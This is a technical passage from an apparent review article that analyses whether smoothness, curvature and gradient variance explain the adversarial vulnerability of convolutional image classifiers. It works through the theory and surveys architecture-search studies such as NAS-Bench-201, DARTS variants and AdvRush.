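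The proof still doesn't cover the networks that Pang and colleagues attacked. A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in the picture, or has no bias, so a change in bias can't reproduce the effect of an arbitrary change in the picture. The proof also treats the loss on one example as if it were the training loss. Training averages over many examples, and upward curvature on one can cancel downward curvature on another, so the average can be smooth even when the loss on individual pictures is sharply curved. An upper bound also can't rank two designs, since the one with the smaller $L$ may still have the more sharply curved input loss. The only remaining evidence that the searched networks are smoother in the input is the set of contour plots, which have the weaknesses already described.

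### How well can a query-based attacker estimate the gradient?

Pang and colleagues argue that low gradient variance lets an attacker estimate the gradient accurately, and that smoothness lets the attacker make good use of the estimate. A white-box attacker doesn't need to estimate the gradient, so the argument about variance can only apply to query-based attacks such as NES.

NES draws random directions $u_j$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and queries the network at $x+\sigma u_j$ and $x-\sigma u_j$. If the loss is linear over that distance, the two answers differ by $2\sigma\,g\cdot u_j$. With $N$ such pairs the estimate is

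$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Its average is $g$, as it should be. Each term has a mean squared length of $(n+2)\|g\|^2$, so its mean squared distance from $g$ is $(n+1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging over $N$ independent pairs divides this by $N$. The typical relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\|\hat g-g\|}{\|g\|}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{N}}$$

With the 200 pairs of queries Pang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the error in the NES estimate is 3.9 times as long as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.25, and for an entry of typical size the estimate has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take 3,073 pairs, or 6,146 queries, per step. With an error this large, we would expect NES to do much worse than PGD in the hard case, as it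 did.

The formula depends only on the number of input values and the number of pairs, not on gradient variance across training examples. A query-based attacker therefore gets equally good estimates from two networks that differ a hundredfold in that variance, as long as both are close to linear around the picture.

Curvature has only a small effect on a single estimate. Constant curvature changes the loss equally at both ends of a pair, so it cancels in the subtraction. Changes in curvature leave an error, which the attacker can reduce by choosing a smaller $\sigma$ until rounding in the network's outputs limits the accuracy.

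Smoothness helps the attacker more over several steps. If the true gradient hardly changes between steps, the attacker's errors partly cancel. Seven steps use 1,400 pairs in total, and the cosine between the sum of the steps and the true gradient rises to about 0.56 if each step follows the estimate itself and not just its signs. If the gradient changes direction at every step, much of this benefit disappears. Pang and colleagues therefore have a sound reason to expect smooth networks to do worse under NES, but that reason is input smoothness, not gradient variance across examples.

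### Curvature and the worst-case loss

Mok and colleagues take their theoretical support from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which studies paths through the space of weights that connect two separately trained networks with the same architecture. At each point on a path, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss under attack and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, and found that the two were highly correlated.

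They also proved a theorem, which Mok and colleagues restate. It has three assumptions:

- The ordinary loss is the same at every point on the path.
- Around each picture, the loss equals its second-order approximation, $J+g\cdot d+\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$.
- The gradient lines up with $v$, the direction of sharpest curvature, so that $c=|g\cdot v|/\|g\|$ approaches 1.

The conclusion is that the worst-case loss within the budget varies with $\lambda_{\max}$ as $c$ approaches 1.

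Working out the limiting case shows that something is missing. If the gradient points exactly along $v$, the worst-case loss is

$$J+\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$$

The assumptions hold $J$ constant but let $\|g\|$ vary. With a budget of 0.1, the loss of a network with gradient size 2 and $\lambda_{\max}=1$ can rise by 0.205. The loss of a network with gradient size 0.5 and $\lambda_{\max}=20$ can rise by only 0.150, despite having twenty times the curvature. The eigenvalue therefore determines which network is easier to attack only if the gradient size also stays roughly constant along the path, or if the curvature is large enough to outweigh its effect. At gradient size 2 and this budget, the curvature term exceeds the gradient term only when $\lambda_{\max}$ is above 40.

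The alignment assumption also excludes the cases where finding an adversarial example is hard. When $c=1$, the gradient points in the worst direction, so one full-length step along it finds the largest rise. In network B, the gradient is perpendicular to the curved direction, so $c=0$ and a single step does badly.

Zhao and colleagues compare different weights within one architecture, at equal ordinary loss. Mok and colleagues apply the theorem more loosely, using it to choose between architectures. Architectures can differ in ordinary loss and gradient size, so the more curved of two architectures could be safer without contradicting the theorem.

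The correlation has a similar problem, because curvature and gradient size tend to rise and fall together in a classifier. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Near a given picture, the scores of such a network are typically linear in the input. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the input gradient then has size $(1-p)\|w\|$ and the sharpest curvature is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores and $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With $\|w\|=10$, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the gradient size from 1 to 0.1 and the curvature from 9 to 0.99, while the distance to the decision boundary roughly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.46. Curvature would predict robustness very well in this example, but so would gradient size or the network's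 confidence.

Low curvature can also come from the masking that Croce and Hein described. Multiplying both scores by 10, starting from $p=0.9$, reduces the gradient size and the curvature to below 0.00001. A ranking by $\lambda_{\max}$ would put that network among the safest, although its decision boundary is still 0.22 from the input.

### What a limited number of steps can do

Zou and colleagues ask a narrower question, namely how much damage PGD can do in a fixed number of steps. They consider the version that divides each gradient by its length before taking a step of size $\alpha$. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, then after $\tau$ steps

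$$J(x_\tau)-J(x_0)\;\le\;\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\|g_t\|+\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\tau$$

This formula comes from applying the defender's side of the inequality at each step and adding up the results. The smoothness constant enters with a plus sign, so a smaller $L$ lowers the upper limit on what the attack can achieve. The formula therefore does not support the idea that smooth losses are easier to attack. Zou and colleagues use it to argue that small gradients slow an attack, and they compare networks on the condition that their smoothness is similar.

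The bound can be very loose. In the main experiments, which compare ways of training the same network, an attack takes up to 250 steps of size 0.3 within a budget of 7. If the gradient has the same size $s$ throughout, the bound after 250 steps is $75s+11.25L$. Applying the basic inequality once to the whole budget gives $7s+24.5L$, which is lower whenever $s$ is more than about a fifth of $L$. The step-by-step bound includes the full length of every step, even movement that the projection undoes.

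Their other result concerns direction. Let $\ell_t$ be the length of the actual step after projection and $u_t$ its direction. The distance the picture ends up from where it began is given by

$$\|x_\tau-x_0\|^2=\sum_t\ell_t^2+2\sum_{i<j}\ell_i\ell_j\,u_i\cdot u_j$$

This expansion of the square of a sum describes the mechanism well. Steps of 0.3 that all point the same way use up a budget of 7 after 24 steps. If each step is perpendicular to all the others, 250 of them move the picture only 4.7 away. If successive steps cancel, the picture ends up where it started. Zou and colleagues combine this expansion with the assumption that the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the best wrong one, can fall by at most $L_m$ per unit of distance. An attack that ends close to its starting point therefore can't have reduced the margin by much.

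A very smooth loss can still send PGD back and forth if its gradients are small. For a gradient of size $s$ to reverse completely over a step of length $\alpha$, the smoothness constant $L$ must be at least $2s/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$, that minimum is only 0.67 for a gradient of size 0.1, compared with about 13 for a gradient of size 2.

Both results apply only to the points that one attack visits, so an adversarial example could still exist elsewhere within the perturbation budget, as the third view allows.

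### When near-constant gradients prove that adversarial examples exist

Smoothness can help determine whether an attack succeeds, as well as how fast it works. This follows from applying the basic inequality to the margin instead of the loss. If the margin is $m$, its gradient has size $G$, and its smoothness constant is $\beta$, then no change of length $r$ can alter the class while $Gr+\beta r^2/2$ is below $m$. A step of length $r$ directly opposite the gradient is certain to reach the boundary when $Gr-\beta r^2/2$ is at least $m$.

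With $m=1$ and $G=2$, a perfectly linear margin puts the boundary 0.5 away. With $\beta=1$, the nearest boundary is between 0.45 and 0.59 away. With $\beta=4$, it could be as close as 0.37, but the inequality no longer guarantees that a boundary exists. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a boundary about $m/G$ away, and whether that is close enough to be dangerous depends on the size of the ratio.

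Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use this kind of argument for untrained convolutional networks with random weights. The networks sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, they prove that one gradient step changes the class with probability at least 95%. The length of the step depends on the network's depth and activation function but doesn't grow with the number of input values, $n$. A typical input's length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the step becomes relatively smaller as images get larger. The step is essentially as short as possible, since even a random linear classifier has its boundary about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ away from an input $x$.

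Their proof sketch uses a continuous path along the gradient in place of the single step. It needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is no larger than some constant $a$.
- The gradient at the input has size at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient therefore has size at least $2C/3$ everywhere in that region. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign must flip. The last fact is that the gradient is nearly constant. Daniely and Mehalel prove this by showing that the influence of each input value becomes tiny as the number of positions in the picture grows, while the other factors that could change the gradient stay bounded.

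This is the strongest theoretical support for the attacker's side of the inequality, because near-constant gradients here help prove that adversarial examples exist, as well as making them easy to find. But the proof also requires the gradient to be large relative to the output. Shrinking $C$ with everything else fixed would move the boundary further away.

The result is of little use for predicting which trained image classifiers are weakest. Its constants are far too large for small pictures. For three layers and an activation with slope 1 everywhere, the proof guarantees a gradient size of only about 0.00014, so with $a=1$ the path would have to be more than 14,000 long. A CIFAR-10 picture with values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 55. The proof also requires the number of channels (the values stored at each position) to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions,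 and not to grow much between layers. A colour picture has three channels, and the first layer of an image classifier usually turns them into dozens. The proof doesn't cover ReLU either, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would.

Even without those restrictions, the theorem would apply to both wide, shallow designs and narrow, deep ones. The guaranteed gradient size falls by a factor of about three with each added layer, but this comes from cautious estimates in the proof and is not evidence that deeper networks resist attack.

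### Gradient size and the number of input values

For attacks that limit each colour value separately, the size of the picture matters in another way. The best first-order attack moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

Consider a single unit with $n$ inputs and random weights of variance $1/n$, a common choice that keeps the output at about the same scale however many inputs there are. Its gradient has a Euclidean length of about 1 whatever $n$ is, but the absolute values of its entries add up to about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. Many tiny effects, all pushed in the same direction, add up to a large one. With a budget of 8/255, the unit's output can change by this much:

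| Picture | Input values | Possible change in output |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.4 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 9.7 |

If the input values lie between −1 and 1, the unit's output on an ordinary picture is typically no larger than 1, so the attacker's change can already outweigh it in a picture as small as those in CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2019 that the summed gradient grows with $\sqrt{n}$ in this way for many standard architectures before training, and concluded that vulnerability at that stage does not depend on how the layers are connected.

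That conclusion is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on wiring, though it leaves room for differences that appear during training. It also can't explain differences between networks that take pictures of the same size, as all seventeen of Pang and colleagues' networks did on each dataset. For those networks, the relevant quantity in the inequality is the size of the trained network's input gradient relative to its margin, but Pang and colleagues reported neither the gradient size nor the margin.

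## Surveys of many architectures

Seventeen networks are too few to show which property of a design correlates with vulnerability. Other researchers have attacked larger collections of networks and looked for what the robust designs have in common. None of them measured gradient variance across examples, though some measured gradient size or curvature.

### Searched networks under stronger attacks

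Pang and colleagues' short PGD attacks couldn't distinguish safe networks from ones that just take longer to attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues ran longer attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks, five found by architecture search and five designed by hand. The attacks had a budget of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, uses the whole budget in a single step. PGD took 10 steps of size 2, and Auto-PGD had 10 restarts. The table gives each group's average accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures.

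| Attack | Hand-designed networks | Searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| FGSM | 51.9% | 59.1% |
| PGD | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Auto-PGD | 22.2% | 7.3% |

The searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM and far worse under PGD. The gap stayed at 15 points under Auto-PGD, though it should have mostly closed if the searched networks were only quicker to attack. This suggests that more images have adversarial examples nearby when the searched networks classify them. The main comparison includes no gradient-free attack, so some of the hand-designed networks' lead may still come from misleading gradients.

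The FGSM results count against smoothness as the reason the searched networks are easier to attack. A single full step is the best possible attack if the gradient keeps the same signs throughout the perturbation budget, so where PGD succeeds and FGSM fails, some of those signs must have changed. FGSM succeeded on about 60% as many images as PGD did on the hand-designed networks, but only 43% as many on the searched ones. By this rough measure, the input loss is less smooth for the searched networks, the opposite of what Pang and colleagues inferred from their contour plots.

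Differences in training could explain part of these results. Devaguptapu and colleagues either used networks that the original authors had trained or trained their own until they matched the published accuracy, so the training recipes differ between networks.

Search doesn't always produce weak networks either. On ImageNet, the two groups had nearly the same top-five accuracy under PGD, at 5.2% for the hand-designed networks and 4.3% for the searched ones. The most robust network was EfficientNet-B4, at 17.0%, which its designers had scaled up from a searched base. These figures are hard to interpret because Auto-PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, left every network more accurate than PGD did.

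To test whether the search or the search space made networks easier to attack, Devaguptapu and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 networks from random DARTS cells. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD (± 4.7 points), while three networks found by searching the same space scored between 7.1% and 9.8%. This suggests that the search is responsible, as does the Random network in Pang and colleagues' study. But four runs with that much spread are weak evidence, and the random networks were also 1.5 points less accurate on clean images.

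### Every network in one search space

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) avoided differences in training by attacking the networks in a complete search space, NAS-Bench-201, which all share one training recipe. The networks differ only in their cell, which has four nodes and six connections. Each connection is a 1 by 1 convolution, a 3 by 3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells, of which 6,466 are distinct.

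They attacked a trained copy of every distinct network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a 120-class set of small ImageNet images. They used FGSM, PGD with 40 steps towards the least likely class, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The main perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1 to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

None of these networks had adversarial training, and attacks with the larger budgets defeat nearly all of them. One example network classified 85.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy was 81.2% with a budget of 0.1, 29.5% with a budget of 1, 3.4% with a budget of 2 and zero with a budget of 4. Any useful ranking under strong attacks therefore has to come from budgets of about 1 or less. A budget of 1 is an eighth of the budget in Pang and colleagues' main tests.

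The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with a budget of 1. The top row gives the best score under each attack separately, so its scores come from different networks. The other rows are averages over 100 runs of local search, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps the ones that improve it.

| Networks | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
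| Best in the space | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| Chosen for ordinary accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% |
| Chosen for FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% |

Under Auto-PGD, the networks chosen for ordinary accuracy scored 35 points below the best. This fits Pang and colleagues' suspicion that searching for performance alone produces vulnerable designs. However, Jung and colleagues don't give the ordinary accuracy of the network that reached 54.0%, so it may be a poor classifier. Choosing networks by FGSM accuracy came within a fraction of a point of the best FGSM score but improved Auto-PGD accuracy by less than 5 points, so resistance to a one-step attack is a poor predictor of resistance to a multi-step attack.

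Wiring made a large difference even at a fixed size. Among 408 networks with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no others in each cell, mean accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. In most of the top 20, one convolution fed into the other, and none of the 20 had a convolution running straight from the cell's input to its output. Shu and colleagues would call these cells deep and narrow, which agrees with Pang and colleagues' view that wide, shallow cells are weak. But the result does not support their suspicion of skip connections, because a skip connection from input to output seemed to do no harm as long as stacked convolutions ran alongside it.

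The averaging weakens both findings. If every budget counts equally, 11 of the 32 values in each mean come from FGSM, while most of the PGD and Auto-PGD values at the larger budgets are near zero. A design can therefore rank high mainly because it resists FGSM, a single-step attack.

### Gradient size and curvature as predictors

Jung and colleagues also computed two properties of every network, before and after training, and compared them with robust accuracy. The first, which is closely related to gradient size, is the overall size of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the measure of curvature that Mok and colleagues use.

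The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every pair of networks, one checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree among $n$ networks with no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The 6,466 networks form 20.9 million pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.4 would mean that the two rankings order 70% of those pairs the same way.

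Gradient smoothness and gradient variance both correlated well with robustness to FGSM, and to the other attacks at small budgets. At larger budgets the correlation broke down, most clearly under Auto-PGD. This is probably because derivatives at the original image are a poorer guide to the loss further away, and because once most networks score near zero, their scores differ too little to rank them meaningfully.

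Jung and colleagues consider both measures a good first guide to robustness, with small values indicating safer networks. At small budgets, the evidence favours Mok and colleagues over Pang and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that curvature is the cause. The curvature term in the basic inequality shrinks with the square of the budget, so gradient size matters most at the small budgets where the correlation holds. Curvature may predict robustness there only because it tends to rise and fall with gradient size. The survey did not compare networks with equal gradient size, which would be a fairer test.

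There is also some doubt about which curvature they measured. They describe it as curvature with respect to the input, but they computed it with GradVis, a tool for analysing the loss as a function of the weights, and they don't mention adapting the tool to inputs.

Even a correctly measured property can affect robustness considerably and still have a rank correlation with it near zero, if robustness first rises with the property and then falls. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern for the curvature of the activation function, with the best robustness under adversarial training at intermediate values.

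### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks avoid the problem of scores near zero because they stay fairly accurate under attacks with a budget of 8. In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2020), Guo, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained one large CIFAR-10 network that contained all their candidate designs. They sampled 1,000 designs from it and trained each for three more passes through the data. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, with a tail of weaker designs.

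Each of the 14 connections in Guo and colleagues' cell can carry a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, so 28 yes-or-no choices describe a design. They fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust. It classified 98.7% of those same 600 designs correctly, and almost all of its 28 weights were positive, so adding a convolution or a skip connection was generally associated with greater robustness. If skip connections made networks vulnerable, one would expect the opposite, at least under adversarial training.

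The effect of density is hard to isolate because denser designs also tend to have more convolutions and more weights. Guo and colleagues found that convolutions between consecutive nodes helped more than convolutions that skipped nodes. This agrees with the advantage of stacked convolutions in NAS-Bench-201.

They also adversarially trained several standard designs and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for ResNet-50 and 45.1% for ResNet-18. The trainability explanation predicts the reverse order. But the difference is small, and WideResNet has over 50% more weights than ResNet-50.

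The survey includes no gradient measurements. In a separate sample of 50 designs, Guo and colleagues measured how much an attack changes a network's internal features, and found larger changes in the later cells of networks that lost more accuracy. This finding describes how the networks fail but doesn't explain why some designs fail more than others.

### Scores computed before training

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed scores that can be computed from just a network's random starting weights. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 of them on the NAS-Bench-201 robustness data. Most of the scores came from earlier work on predicting ordinary accuracy.

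They fitted a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest. The table gives its $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Scores used | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
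| All 15 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| The most important one | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

A single score predicts ordinary accuracy well but barely predicts accuracy under PGD or Auto-PGD. Results varied by dataset, and on ImageNet16-120 one score reached 0.64 for Auto-PGD. Jacobian size and the Hessian eigenvalue were both among the 15 scores, but neither was the most important for any attack. Lukasik and colleagues warn that it is hard to divide importance between correlated scores. Still, the results count against any theory that relies on one of these properties alone.

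Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, designed a score specifically for robustness. They start from a bound on how fast training reduces a network's error:

$$\|y-f_t(x)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}\,\|y-f_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the network's output after training for time $t$, and $y$ is the correct answer. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per image. Each entry is the dot product of the output's parameter gradients for two images, and measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. The bound assumes that this matrix stays constant during training.

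Applying the bound to adversarial examples would give a limit on the error under attack, but it would require generating those examples. Feng and colleagues avoid this by replacing the kernel's smallest eigenvalue with its average entry on ordinary images, and the initial error under attack with the input curvature at the initial weights. Their score is minus the product of an exponential of the average kernel entry and an estimate of the curvature, so lower curvature gives a higher score.

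Neither substitution is reliable. If 25 pictures have identical gradients of length 1, the average entry in the matrix of the gradients' dot products is 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0. If the gradients are instead all perpendicular, the average falls to 0.04 and the smallest eigenvalue rises to 1. The curvature substitution relies on Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the gradient lines up with the most curved direction. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that this alignment holds fairly well after adversarial training, but they compute the score before any training. They also estimate curvature over a distance of 50. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 29 times as long as the largest change that a budget of 8 allows.

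The kernel average equals the squared length of the average gradient, so among networks whose individual gradients are equally long, a high average means low variance across examples. Xu and colleagues proposed this average in 2021 as a score for ordinary accuracy, because it predicts low training loss. Feng and colleagues tested eight scores on 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space, and this one had the strongest *negative* correlation with robust accuracy. Of the results in these surveys, this one best supports Pang and colleagues' link between trainability and vulnerability, but the support is indirect because long gradients also raise the average.

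Their own score had the strongest positive correlation with robust accuracy on those 223 networks. It did less well on NAS-Bench-201. With a budget of 0.1, $\tau$ was 0.38, meaning that the score and the robust accuracy ranked 69% of pairs in the same order. With larger budgets, $\tau$ rose to about 0.47 under FGSM, but the correlation weakened slightly under PGD and disappeared under Auto-PGD and Square Attack. Feng and colleagues suspect that accuracies near zero explain this. That is plausible for Auto-PGD but less so for Square Attack, which left the networks in Jung and colleagues' table far more accurate than PGD did.

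The score worked well as a search tool on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs and adversarially trained the one with the best score, which reached 50.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained DARTS, a searched network, reached 46.8%, between ResNet-18 at 43.2% and DenseNet-121 at 47.5%, so this comparison shows no general weakness in searched networks after adversarial training.

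On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the winner was more accurate than PDARTS under FGSM (32.8% against 24.4%) but less accurate under 20 steps of PGD (15.7% against 22.7%). One would expect a drop that large between one step and twenty from a sharply curved loss, although the score had favoured low curvature. Most of the 100 highest-scoring designs had no skip connections, and Feng and colleagues think the score may overrate such networks, which are often hard to train.

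### Other datasets and other kinds of network

Robustness rankings of architectures don't carry over well even between image datasets. When Jung and colleagues compared the same architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, robustness to FGSM correlated positively between datasets, but for the multi-step attacks the correlation was close to zero or negative. Accuracies near zero may account for some of this, but a fixed property of the architecture can't by itself explain a ranking that changes with the data.

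Each search space also fixes much of the design in advance. Every NAS-Bench-201 network has the same outer layout and takes its operations from the same set of five, so the survey can't show what happens when those change. *NERO-Net* (2026) raises a similar concern about searches for robust architectures, noting that many use cell-based spaces and that adversarial training makes it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution.

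All of these surveys cover convolutional image classifiers, and none measures smoothness or gradient variance in vision transformers or language models. The attack would also need a different form for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens and an attacker can't move a word slightly along the input gradient.

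## Experiments that change the architecture

Surveys compare designs that differ in many ways at once, so researchers can learn more about causes by changing one feature of a design and attacking it again. Two groups have done something like this within the DARTS family, with opposite aims. Pang and colleagues took a DARTS cell and removed features they associate with smooth losses, while Mok and colleagues steered the DARTS search toward designs with smoother input losses. Both groups reported more robust networks.

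### Deeper DARTS cells without skip connections

Pang and colleagues made three variants of the DARTS cell. In the first, they rewired the cell so that its longest path has five connections, the most that four intermediate nodes allow. (The original cell's longest path has three connections according to their table of cells, but two according to their text.) In the second, they replaced the skip connections with 3 by 3 convolutions, and in the third they made both changes. They then repeated their CIFAR-10 attacks with the same settings.

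| Cell | Evasion, easy case | Evasion, hard case | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Deeper, no skip connections | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

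With 1,000 pictures per test, the sampling error on the 21-point drop in the hard case is about 2 points, so the choice of pictures can't explain the drop. The fall in the membership score is only about twice its sampling error. Extra depth also made the network much harder to copy, and replacing the skip connections made it slightly harder still.

The deeper cells were less resistant to poisoning, losing about 7 percentage points more accuracy than DARTS when 40% of the training labels were corrupted. Pang and colleagues suggest that deep cells have trouble fitting both the clean and the corrupted data. But they had attributed the searched networks' losses under poisoning to fitting corrupted data too easily. If fitting data too easily and having trouble fitting it can both make a network more vulnerable, trainability doesn't predict which design will resist poisoning. The poisoning runs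 also lasted only 50 passes through the data, compared with 600 for ordinary training, which may put a slow-training cell at a disadvantage.

Pang and colleagues did not remeasure smoothness or gradient variance after changing the cells, so their experiment tests the effects of depth and skip connections but does not show whether either property also changed. Shu and colleagues' results suggest that extra depth makes the loss less smooth in the weights and the gradient more variable, but that changing a cell's operations hardly affects how fast it trains. If this also holds when convolutions replace skip connections, evasion success fell by 12 points while training speed hardly changed, and something else must have caused the fall.

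Size is one possible explanation. The variants without skip connections are larger networks, because a convolution has weights and a skip connection doesn't. Accuracy on clean images may have changed too. Pang and colleagues warn that such changes tend to reduce performance, but they don't report this accuracy for the variants.

The attacks were also as short as before, so the changes may only have slowed PGD down. The paper doesn't report how the deeper cells fare after 100 steps or under Square Attack.

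Pang and colleagues also suggested changing the search. DARTS could take five training steps instead of one before it evaluates a candidate, or multiply the weight of every skip connection by a factor below 1. These changes would test their explanation of why search produces weak designs more directly than the variants in the table, which were made by editing a finished cell.

### How AdvRush penalises curvature

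AdvRush adds a curvature penalty to the DARTS search, which Mok and colleagues justify with Zhao and colleagues' theorem. The search works as follows:

1. It splits the CIFAR-10 training set in half. One half trains the ordinary weights of the supernet, the large network that contains all the candidate operations. The other half adjusts the mixing weights.
2. For 50 passes through the data it runs without the penalty, because the loss surface of an untrained supernet says little about the designs inside it.
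3. For ten more passes, it computes the input gradient at each picture $x$ in the second half, moves the picture a distance $h=1.5$ along the signs of that gradient, and computes the gradient again. The penalty is the length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. It multiplies the penalty by a strength $\gamma=0.01$, adds it to the loss, and adjusts the mixing weights to lower the total. The ordinary weights continue to follow the ordinary loss.
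5. It picks the final operations as DARTS does. Mok and colleagues then train the resulting design from scratch, without the penalty.

In symbols, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\|,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\ell(x))\|}$$

If the curvature is constant, this equals $h\|Hz\|$, where $H$ is the input Hessian. A distance of 1.5 is sensible because, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, it moves each value by about 7 on the 0–255 scale, just inside the usual budget of 8.

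The direction is a weaker choice, since the penalty only measures how the gradient changes along $z$. Network B in the earlier example, with its gently sloping floor and steep walls, would get a penalty of zero because its gradient doesn't change along the floor. A design can also lower the penalty with smaller gradients everywhere, so a search for low curvature may partly select for small gradients.

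### AdvRush after ordinary and adversarial training

Mok and colleagues trained each of seven designs on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once adversarially with 7-step PGD. All attacks had a budget of 8. RobNet-free comes from Guo and colleagues' search, and RACL comes from another search for robust designs.

| Design | Weights (millions) | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: FGSM | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: PGD, 20 steps | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
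|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 95.8% | 50.7% | 84.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 96.0% | 45.5% | 86.0% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 97.5% | 50.6% | 85.2% | 50.5% | 46.8% |
| PDARTS | 3.4 | 97.5% | 54.5% | 85.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 96.4% | 37.0% | 85.0% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 96.8% | 52.4% | 84.6% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 97.6% | 55.9% | 87.3% | 53.1% | 50.0% |

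After ordinary training, the AdvRush network has the highest accuracy under FGSM, at 55.91%, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Mok and colleagues explain in an appendix that they use FGSM for this comparison because the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under PGD is "near-zero". They give no separate PGD figures, so the paper doesn't show whether AdvRush does better than DARTS under PGD without adversarial training.

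The gap between the two attacks is also a reason to doubt that the network is smooth. For more than half of the pictures, FGSM fails but PGD finds an adversarial example within the same budget. The signs of the gradient must therefore change along PGD's path, as in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests, so the loss must be strongly curved at that distance. The network was found by searching for low curvature, but after ordinary training its curvature was not low, at least at the scale of the attack.

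The results from adversarially trained networks are better evidence. AdvRush has 50.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.2 points above DARTS and 1.5 above PDARTS, and it also has the highest accuracy on clean images. Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the lead, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

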